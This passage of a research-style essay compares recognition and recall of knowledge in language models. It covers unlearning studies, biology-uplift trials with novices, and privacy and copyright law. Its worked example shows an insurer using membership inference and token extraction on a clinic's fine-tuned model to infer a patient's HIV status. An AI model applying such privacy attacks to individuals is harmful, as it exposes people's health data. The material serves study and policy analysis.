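A model with little exposure to a subject can also catch up very quickly on some measures. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of the data that was most medical, then trained models with up to a billion weights. The largest was pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens, and it needed about 100,000 more, from medical papers, to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. Someone who believed this model had been unlearned rather than filtered would have taken its fast recovery as strong evidence of hidden medical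 knowledge.

The two experiments measured different things, which may help explain why this result seems to conflict with the resistance to 300 million tokens of training that O'Brien and colleagues found. Loss on medical papers falls as soon as a model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could identify the right answers to specific questions, which requires knowing particular facts. The models also differed in size and subject, and Glarou and Jaggi's filter left some medical content in the data, so the difference in measurement may not be the full explanation.

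Slow relearning is just as ambiguous, because the time it takes partly reflects how hard a model is to train on a subject, whatever it has stored. Glarou and Jaggi trained other models on the filtered data but regularly interrupted the training to lower the probability the models assigned to some of the removed medical documents. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone, even though it had seen medical documents and the other model had not.

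A more informative experiment retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others that do not follow from them. A never-exposed control gets the same retraining, and the comparison is

evidence of retention = share of untrained facts the unlearned model regains − share the control gets right

Suppose the unlearned model answers 40% of the untrained questions after retraining. If the control answers 35%, most of the apparent recovery comes from guessing, related knowledge or practice with the format. If the control answers 5%, most of the knowledge behind the unlearned model's correct answers must have survived unlearning. Song and colleagues used this design, which makes their revival rates better evidence than a simple before-and-after score.

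Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, so a single control is an inexact standard. When Yang and Yeung repeated the training of their controls, the loss shifted by more than 0.93 on one fact in ten. Differences smaller than that are weak evidence about whether a fact survived.

The greater difficulty is cost, since a control for a leading commercial model would require a second full training run, so most of these studies use small models and invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, a rare pair for studying real scientific material. Other researchers can unlearn hazardous biology from the unfiltered model and compare it with the filtered one, which read far less about the subject. The filtered model is still only an approximate control, because a keyword filter is bound to miss some relevant documents.

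## Which kind of memory matters for misuse?

Recognition and recall matter for misuse only if they change what people can do. Researchers measure this as uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. A person who lacks an answer needs a source for it, while a person who already has one may only want to check it. If a model can search for documents, the knowledge stored in its weights may matter less to both.

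### Producing, judging and looking things up

One view is that a model helps people who lack information only if it can produce that information. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, comes close to this view in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in the publication Transformer. Götting sees a stark difference between typing a question to get all the information put together and searching for the pieces oneself, probably without success.

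Results on harmless facts also fit this view. For instance, Gekhman and colleagues' probe could not pick out a right answer that the model had never produced. But neither source tests the view directly. A direct test would give novices two models that recognise answers equally well but differ in how many they can recall.

Another view is that a model that can only judge may still help someone who already has material. The closest evidence is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which compares people who could use language models with people who had only the internet. Corrections of major errors, as counted by a language model, were 37 percentage points more common in the answers of people with models, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 67. Zhang and colleagues suggest that error correction may explain these people's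 better results more than explanations or information gathering.

However, only 12% of the participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help. The models could also write full answers, so the study cannot show whether a model that only recognises answers would have helped anyone. No published trial seems to have tested such a model.

Others argue that a model's own memory matters less once it can find and read documents. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models support this, since they did well on questions when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. According to Transformer, early sceptics about biological risk from AI doubted that models could give anyone knowledge that search engines did not already offer. But if Götting is right that models help by putting pieces of information together, a model could do this with little hazardous knowledge of its own.

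In one task studied by Zhang and colleagues, every participant received the key scientific paper. Participants with models scored 53%, about the same as the 58% scored by those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to add because participants only had to read the paper, not search for it. But the models had not received the paper, some refused to answer, and the participants' instructions lacked a required section. The result is therefore weak evidence about what people gain from having the right document, and it does not show what a model can do with documents it finds.

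### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of what novices can do in a laboratory with a model's help. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

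Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions, with no human guidance. The tasks model the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group a participant was in.

The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) achieved this. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

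The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences in the full sample was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, which was a significant difference.

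People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. The model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

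The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. As a result, if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect more than a quarter of the time. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as a positive trend that did not reach statistical significance.

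### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much greater uplift when all the work was on a computer. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and each typically did one task, either with models or without.

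Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The models' safeguards seem to have made little difference, since 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with language models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts without them 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four problem sets where the two were compared. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

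The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25.3%, while the models alone scored 49.2%. The novices evidently didn't get the models' best answers, or didn't accept them.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the two studies found such different effects. If accuracy starts at 5%, the confidence interval in the computer study corresponds to multiplying it by 2.4 to 5.3. The range for a typical laboratory task, 0.74 to 2.62, barely overlaps that interval.

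Problem format may explain part of the difference. Five of the eight computer sets listed answer options, so participants could improve their scores by recognising right answers with a model's help. In the laboratory, they had to produce something that worked. But format can't be the whole explanation, because novices with models also scored 77.8% on a programming task that listed no options, compared with 16.7% for novices without models.

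*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found a similar difference among working scientists, who use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

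### Wrong answers that a novice cannot spot

Models were already doing well on written biology tests before the laboratory trial began. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an essay by one of the trial's researchers, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Hong and colleagues give several reasons why such scores may overstate how useful a model is to a novice.

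Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. They can also notice a wrong or incomplete answer and ask a better question. A novice may be unable to do either. An expert can get useful help from a model that sometimes recalls the wrong thing, because the expert can recognise the mistake.

The participants may also have gotten less help from the models than the models could give. For example, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. But neither the amount of text exchanged with the models nor the number of images predicted success at growing cells, so more use was not clearly better. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

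Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show how much damage wrong advice may have done. One task began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The trial's original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who reached this stage as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to complete the task, so lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

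But the participants' notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 of the 60 had used the right materials and a suitable method. The 12 successes amount to 41% when measured against those 29, compared with 21% against the original 56.

The 41% figure may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with a workable plan. Still, about half the people who reached this stage never had a workable plan, so their failure doesn't show that they couldn't do the hands-on work. The model group also requested materials sooner than the internet group but chose correctly at a similar rate, as one would expect if the models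 gave quick answers that were often wrong.

Participants in the computer study also had trouble judging their answers, though access to models helped somewhat. Most of those with models (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, but when they reported being 100% confident, they scored only about 45%. People with only the internet scored about 35% at the same level of confidence.

### Skill that is hard to write down

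Someone who gets a correct answer may still be unable to use it. *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on the site Second Thoughts, describes an enormous gap between having instructions and carrying them out successfully. Biologists fill that gap with tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and comes from practice, mentoring and repeated failure. In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she draws on an oral history of the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes to argue that access to technology was not what made the weapons hard to develop.

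The term "tacit knowledge" covers very different kinds of skill. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes expert judgement that someone could write down but usually has not, bodily skill such as muscle memory, and knowledge spread across the members of a group. A language model might recall some of the first kind if anyone has put it in writing. It can describe a bodily skill, but a person still has to practise it.

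Jia and colleagues argue that inexperience in a laboratory is weaker protection than many people assume. By their estimate, people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but say that grouping all these skills together makes the barrier look higher than it is.

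The laboratory trial gives some support to both sides. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But hardly anyone in either group completed all three core tasks. Both groups also rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that seeing someone do the work taught them things that text did not.

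### What newer models may change

No laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026 seems to have been published. Participants in the 2025 trial mostly used models released before or soon after it began, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running, according to METR's essay. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes in the transcripts and cope much better with poorly written prompts. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, since wrong advice was part of the problem, but it does not show how many more novices would finish the work.

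Current models still struggle with some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked them what to do next. The answers from the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right one to run next.

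Reilly and colleagues report that one-sentence hints showed the agents had the relevant knowledge. This resembles the gap between cued and uncued recall of facts, although a hint can also supply part of the reasoning. The scores probably understate how well the agents handle ordinary decisions, because the researchers reworked any task that a model solved too easily. Tests with tidier material could overstate that ability. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI warns that benchmarks built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

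### Which evidence applies to which user

For a novice, a high recognition score is weak evidence about risk, because the novice does not have the right answer to show the model and the score does not measure whether the model would supply it. Recognition may matter more for someone who already has material or expertise, but how much more is unknown. A low score can be more reassuring for both kinds of user if the model works normally on other subjects, because it suggests that the weights hold little of the knowledge. It is much less reassuring if the model can read documents that contain the answers.

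A recall score measures the facts a model can provide when someone asks the right question. Testers should let the model reason before it answers, since this can recover many facts that it otherwise fails to state. The score is most informative about users who can recognise a mistake and ask again. Novices will often get less from the model than the score suggests, but they can sometimes get more. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. This result needs caution because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

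A trial gives the most direct evidence of what people can do with a model, but only for people like the participants, using similar models on similar tasks. METR's essay points out that a trial measures the model's ability together with the user's ability to draw on it. A trial may therefore underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. The laboratory trial provides little evidence about teams of experts, and according to the essay, trials with such teams would probably be much harder to design.

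Success in that trial also does not mean that someone could cause harm. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they divided the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters predicted that even if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only about double.

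## Which kind of memory matters for privacy and the law?

A model that can only recognise a dangerous answer is of little use to a novice, who has no answer to show it. Privacy is different because the person testing the model may already have the text. An insurer, employer or former partner may hold a document about someone and want to know only whether it was in a certain training set. They can find out by testing whether the model recognises the document, and that knowledge alone can harm the person. Extraction, by contrast, does harm by revealing something the tester did not have.

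### One record, two tests

Anna Berg, an invented patient, attends a clinic that treats only people with HIV. Her record opens with a paragraph she wrote about her job, sleep and family, without mentioning HIV. She later pasted the same paragraph into a life insurance application. The clinic has fine-tuned a language model on its patients' records, and the insurer has gained access to it.

The insurer runs a membership test on the paragraphs of all 10,000 applicants, 100 of whom are patients at the clinic. Suppose the test catches 66% of the patients and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about what Ilić and colleagues achieved with one fine-tuned model. It then flags 66 patients and 99 other applicants. Anna is among the 165 applicants flagged, which raises the chance that she is a patient from 1% to 40%.

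The model has written nothing about Anna, but the insurer has reason to suspect that she has HIV and may turn her down. The insurer may also turn down the 99 applicants whom the test wrongly flagged, so a test with many false alarms can still do a lot of harm.

Anna's record continues with 40 tokens about her treatment, which the insurer has never seen. To extract them, the insurer gives the model her paragraph and lets it continue. If the model gives the true tokens an average probability of 0.6 (a geometric mean), random sampling reproduces all 40 about once in 750 million attempts. If the average is 0.98, it reproduces them in about 45% of attempts, and the insurer learns what treatment she receives and when it began.

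The harm from the membership test depends on what the records in the training set have in common. If the set were the public web, the insurer would learn almost nothing from finding that it included a page about Anna. Extraction could still hurt her, for instance by revealing a phone number from a page she had since taken down.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. Anna therefore has rights over the model itself only if its weights hold personal data.

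The data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg thinks that language models do not store personal data. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a model stores only fragments of words and the relationships between them. The name "Mia Müller", for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anyone. The paper adds that an output may match the training data by coincidence, and that deliberate extraction takes so much skill and effort that it may not count under EU case law, which considers only lawful and proportionate means of identifying someone.

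The argument from fragments is weak. The letters of the alphabet do not refer to anyone either, but a file made of letters can contain a medical record. Whether a model stores personal data depends on how likely its weights make the right sequence of fragments. The argument from effort is stronger, but how strong it is depends on the model and the methods available at the time, so it cannot show that language models in general store no personal data.

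The Hamburg DPA also says that membership inference shows only how likely it is that certain data were used in training, not whether the model stores them. This is right about content, since the insurer's test does not recover any of Anna's treatment notes. But the test works only because training on her record changed the weights, and that change lets the insurer infer that her record was used.

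Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to ensure that the GDPR is applied consistently, took a different view. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators have to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain them, intentionally or not, through queries. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

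The test applies to every person, so a low average extraction rate is not enough. The EDPB expects that a public model may need more testing than one that only a company's employees can use. It also suggests that regulators ask for documents including the ratio of training data to parameters. This is sensible because Morris and colleagues found membership much easier to detect when a model had little training data for its size.

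The opinion is less clear about recognition alone. It calls membership inference a risk and lists it among the attacks a developer could test for, but its two conditions concern getting personal data out of the model. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) go further, saying that membership inference may itself reveal information about a person. In their example, someone can work out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that a man called Alex belongs to a rowing club. The guidelines are a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

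Under the draft, an inference counts against anonymity if it is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it can affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data in question, and could not have come from general knowledge or from facts about the wider population. The insurer's inference about Anna seems to meet both conditions.

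One way to check whether an inference relies on a person's record is to test whether it still works on a version of the data made without that record. For a model, researchers make this comparison with a never-exposed control. If a model trained without Anna's record gave her paragraph an equally low loss, the insurer could learn nothing from its score about whether she was a patient.

The EDPB requires an inference to be reliable enough for someone to single a person out and treat them differently, but it does not have to be certain. In one of the draft's examples, someone tries to infer the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but this does not count because they cannot tell which one. The draft sets no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether a 40% chance would be enough in Anna's case.

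The answer can also depend on who has the data. Following recent EU case law, the EDPB accepts that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Anna's insurer can test for her paragraph because it has a copy, which a stranger would lack. Failing a criterion does not settle the question, because the draft then calls for further analysis of whether the person can be identified.

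### Does an unlearned model satisfy the right to erasure?

In certain cases, the GDPR lets people demand that an organisation delete their personal data. If Hamburg is right, Anna can make this demand about a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not about the model. If a model can contain personal data, as the EDPB believes, she may be able to demand that the clinic remove hers from the weights.

The safest way to comply is to retrain the model without her record, but this can be extremely expensive. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement over whether people can insist on it. Some legal scholars say they can, because full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee. The French authority, CNIL, says a developer may in principle refuse because of the cost. CNIL also suggests that developers usually cannot identify a particular person within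 a model, which could be another ground for refusing. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that this could become a dangerous loophole if regulators interpret it too broadly.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, acknowledge that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. If a developer has unintentionally collected sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, and the model reveals them, the draft asks for immediate measures such as better output filters. It suggests considering unlearning in the longer term, and describes it as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the draft's openness about these limitations but objects that its requirements do not always take them into account.

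A filter can prevent recall without affecting recognition. If the clinic blocked every output that mentioned Anna, the chatbot would no longer reveal her treatment, but the weights would be unchanged. Anyone who could obtain the model's token probabilities could still run the same membership test.

Unlearning changes the weights, but it may not remove the data. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained a model to memorise these details and then used five unlearning methods to remove some of them. After one method, the model typically answered questions about the unlearned postcodes with nonsense, yet an audit with full access to the model recovered up to 97% of them. The other methods had similar problems.

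Invented personal details are a cleaner test than hazardous knowledge of whether forgotten information is still in a model's weights. Nobody can work out one person's postcode from another's, so if an audit recovers most of the forgotten postcodes, the weights must still contain them. With biology or computer security, a model might infer a forgotten fact from related ones that weren't targeted for removal.

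The 97% is a best case for the auditors, though, because they had the model's weights and knew which method had been used. The model had also been trained to memorise each detail, using four differently worded questions. Auditors could probably recover much less of a real record that appeared only once among billions of training tokens.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sleeping Secrets* that later training restored private associations in a model that had once learned them, but not in a matched model that had never learned them. The effect was much weaker after explicit unlearning.

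These results suggest that a developer cannot prove it has complied with the right to erasure just by showing that the model no longer gives the answer, though they do not imply that every trace must be removed. If regulators apply the opinion's test of reasonably likely means, an unlearned model might pass when outsiders can only chat with it but fail when anyone can download its weights.

Unlearning can create a new privacy problem. Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which comparing a model before and after unlearning made membership inference more successful or exposed the deleted data. With an open-weight model, other people may already have the earlier version. They may also have built new models from it without Anna or the original developer knowing.

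### Is there a copy in the weights?

Copyright infringement depends on whether someone has copied protected expression without permission, regardless of whether the text reveals anything about a person. A developer may make a copy when it collects training data, the weights may contain one, and the model may produce one in its output. Recognition is useful evidence about whether the developer copied the text during collection, but whether the weights or the output contain a copy depends much more on recall.

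Most earlier studies reported average extraction rates over a whole training set, but a court has to decide whether someone copied a particular work. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested 14 open-weight models on 200 individual books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would produce exactly the next 50. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 overlapping passages.

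Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it wrote out a nearly perfect copy of the whole text.

These results contradict both the developers' argument in the copyright lawsuits that models contain only general statistical patterns and the authors' argument that a model stores copies of everything it was trained on. Because memorisation varies so much between books and models, Cooper and colleagues expect it to complicate class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of all. They also point out that their threshold for extraction, a probability of 0.1%, is a scientific standard. A court may see little practical risk in a passage that takes a thousand attempts to reproduce.

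In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of works it was trained on. In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over its models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

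The court ruled in GEMA's favour, holding that the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics in the chatbot's replies were both reproductions under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). An exception for text and data mining covered copying while preparing training data, but not the memorisation. According to CMS, this was because the model had taken in the lyrics themselves and not just abstract information about them. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

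According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" and considered that the details of memorisation could remain open. Because the lyrics could be obtained without deceptive prompts, the court inferred that the weights contained a copy. Inferring a copy from recall is reasonable for long and distinctive texts. The court's finding contradicts the Hamburg authority's claim that a model produces everything anew and never reproduces stored text, although the two were applying different laws.

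The London case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, was about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty dropped its claims about training and output during the trial. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. The High Court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but ruled that this one was not, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's images.

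The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In Munich, GEMA could show that the model output the lyrics. In London, Getty mainly argued that making the model had involved copying, not that anyone could extract its pictures from the weights. A British court could still find that a model contains a copy if it reproduces a whole book, and a German court could find no copy in a model that has kept only a faint trace of a song.

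Neither ruling settles the law. OpenAI appealed the Munich ruling in early December 2025, and the case could eventually reach the EU's highest court (MME, 2026). HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The judge in London gave Getty permission to appeal. In the United States, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not analyse whether weights are copies. Taylor Wessing reports that the court considered memorisation only as a possible harm to the market for the books, and found little proof that the model reproduced them.

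A text that a model recognises but cannot reproduce would probably not count as a copy under the Munich court's reasoning, because it is not reproducibly fixed. Cooper and colleagues note that a copy in the weights might matter to US copyright law even if nobody can practically extract it. Their point assumes that the weights contain the text in some form, but the trace that a single reading usually leaves is far too weak to reconstruct the text from.

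### What membership scores and failed extraction can prove

Membership scores cannot prove that a developer trained a model on a certain book, according to Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, a 2024 paper cited in the EDPB's opinion. They argue that a score is convincing only if the book's author can show how often the test would wrongly indicate that a model was trained on the book. Measuring this error rate requires models trained in the same way without the book. Outsiders cannot produce them because they do not know exactly what is in the training data and cannot afford to train a leading model again.

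The objection is about proving that a model retains traces of a document, not about whether it does. Banaei and colleagues could measure these traces because they had an almost exact reference model and had randomly chosen which documents the model would read. An author suing a developer has neither advantage.

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence that a model was trained on a text. One is extraction of the text itself. The other requires the author to prepare before publication by writing, say, 1,000 similar random strings, picking one by chance and publishing only that one with the book. A model that has never seen the published string is no more likely to give it the lowest loss than any of the other 999, so the chance of a false positive is 1 in 1,000. The author knows this rate without training any models. The method cannot help with books that are already out, and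 it proves only that the developer used a copy containing the string, not that the model memorized the rest of the book.

The same score can be too weak for a court and strong enough to hurt Anna, because a court has to apply a standard of proof. The insurer can act on a 40% chance that she is a patient without justifying its suspicion to anyone. If Anna sued the clinic for using her record, she would have to show that it more likely than not did so, and a 40% chance falls short of that.

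Failed extraction is also poor evidence for a developer who claims that a model does not hold a text. A passage may come out only with a longer prompt or after many more attempts, and a chatbot's filters may block text that the model itself would produce. Hayes and colleagues found that a model can also keep a detectable trace of a text that it has no realistic chance of reproducing. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that people who can test a model only from outside may wrongly conclude that it does not hold their data. The EDPB's opinion likewise treats a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered.

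The burden of proof determines who benefits from this uncertainty. An author who sues over a book normally has to show that the developer copied it, so a failed extraction weakens the author's case even if the model has memorised the text. Under the GDPR, a developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with documentation. The EDPB says that if a regulator cannot confirm from this documentation that the developer's measures were effective, the regulator may find that the developer has failed to meet its obligations, even if nobody has extracted anyone's data.
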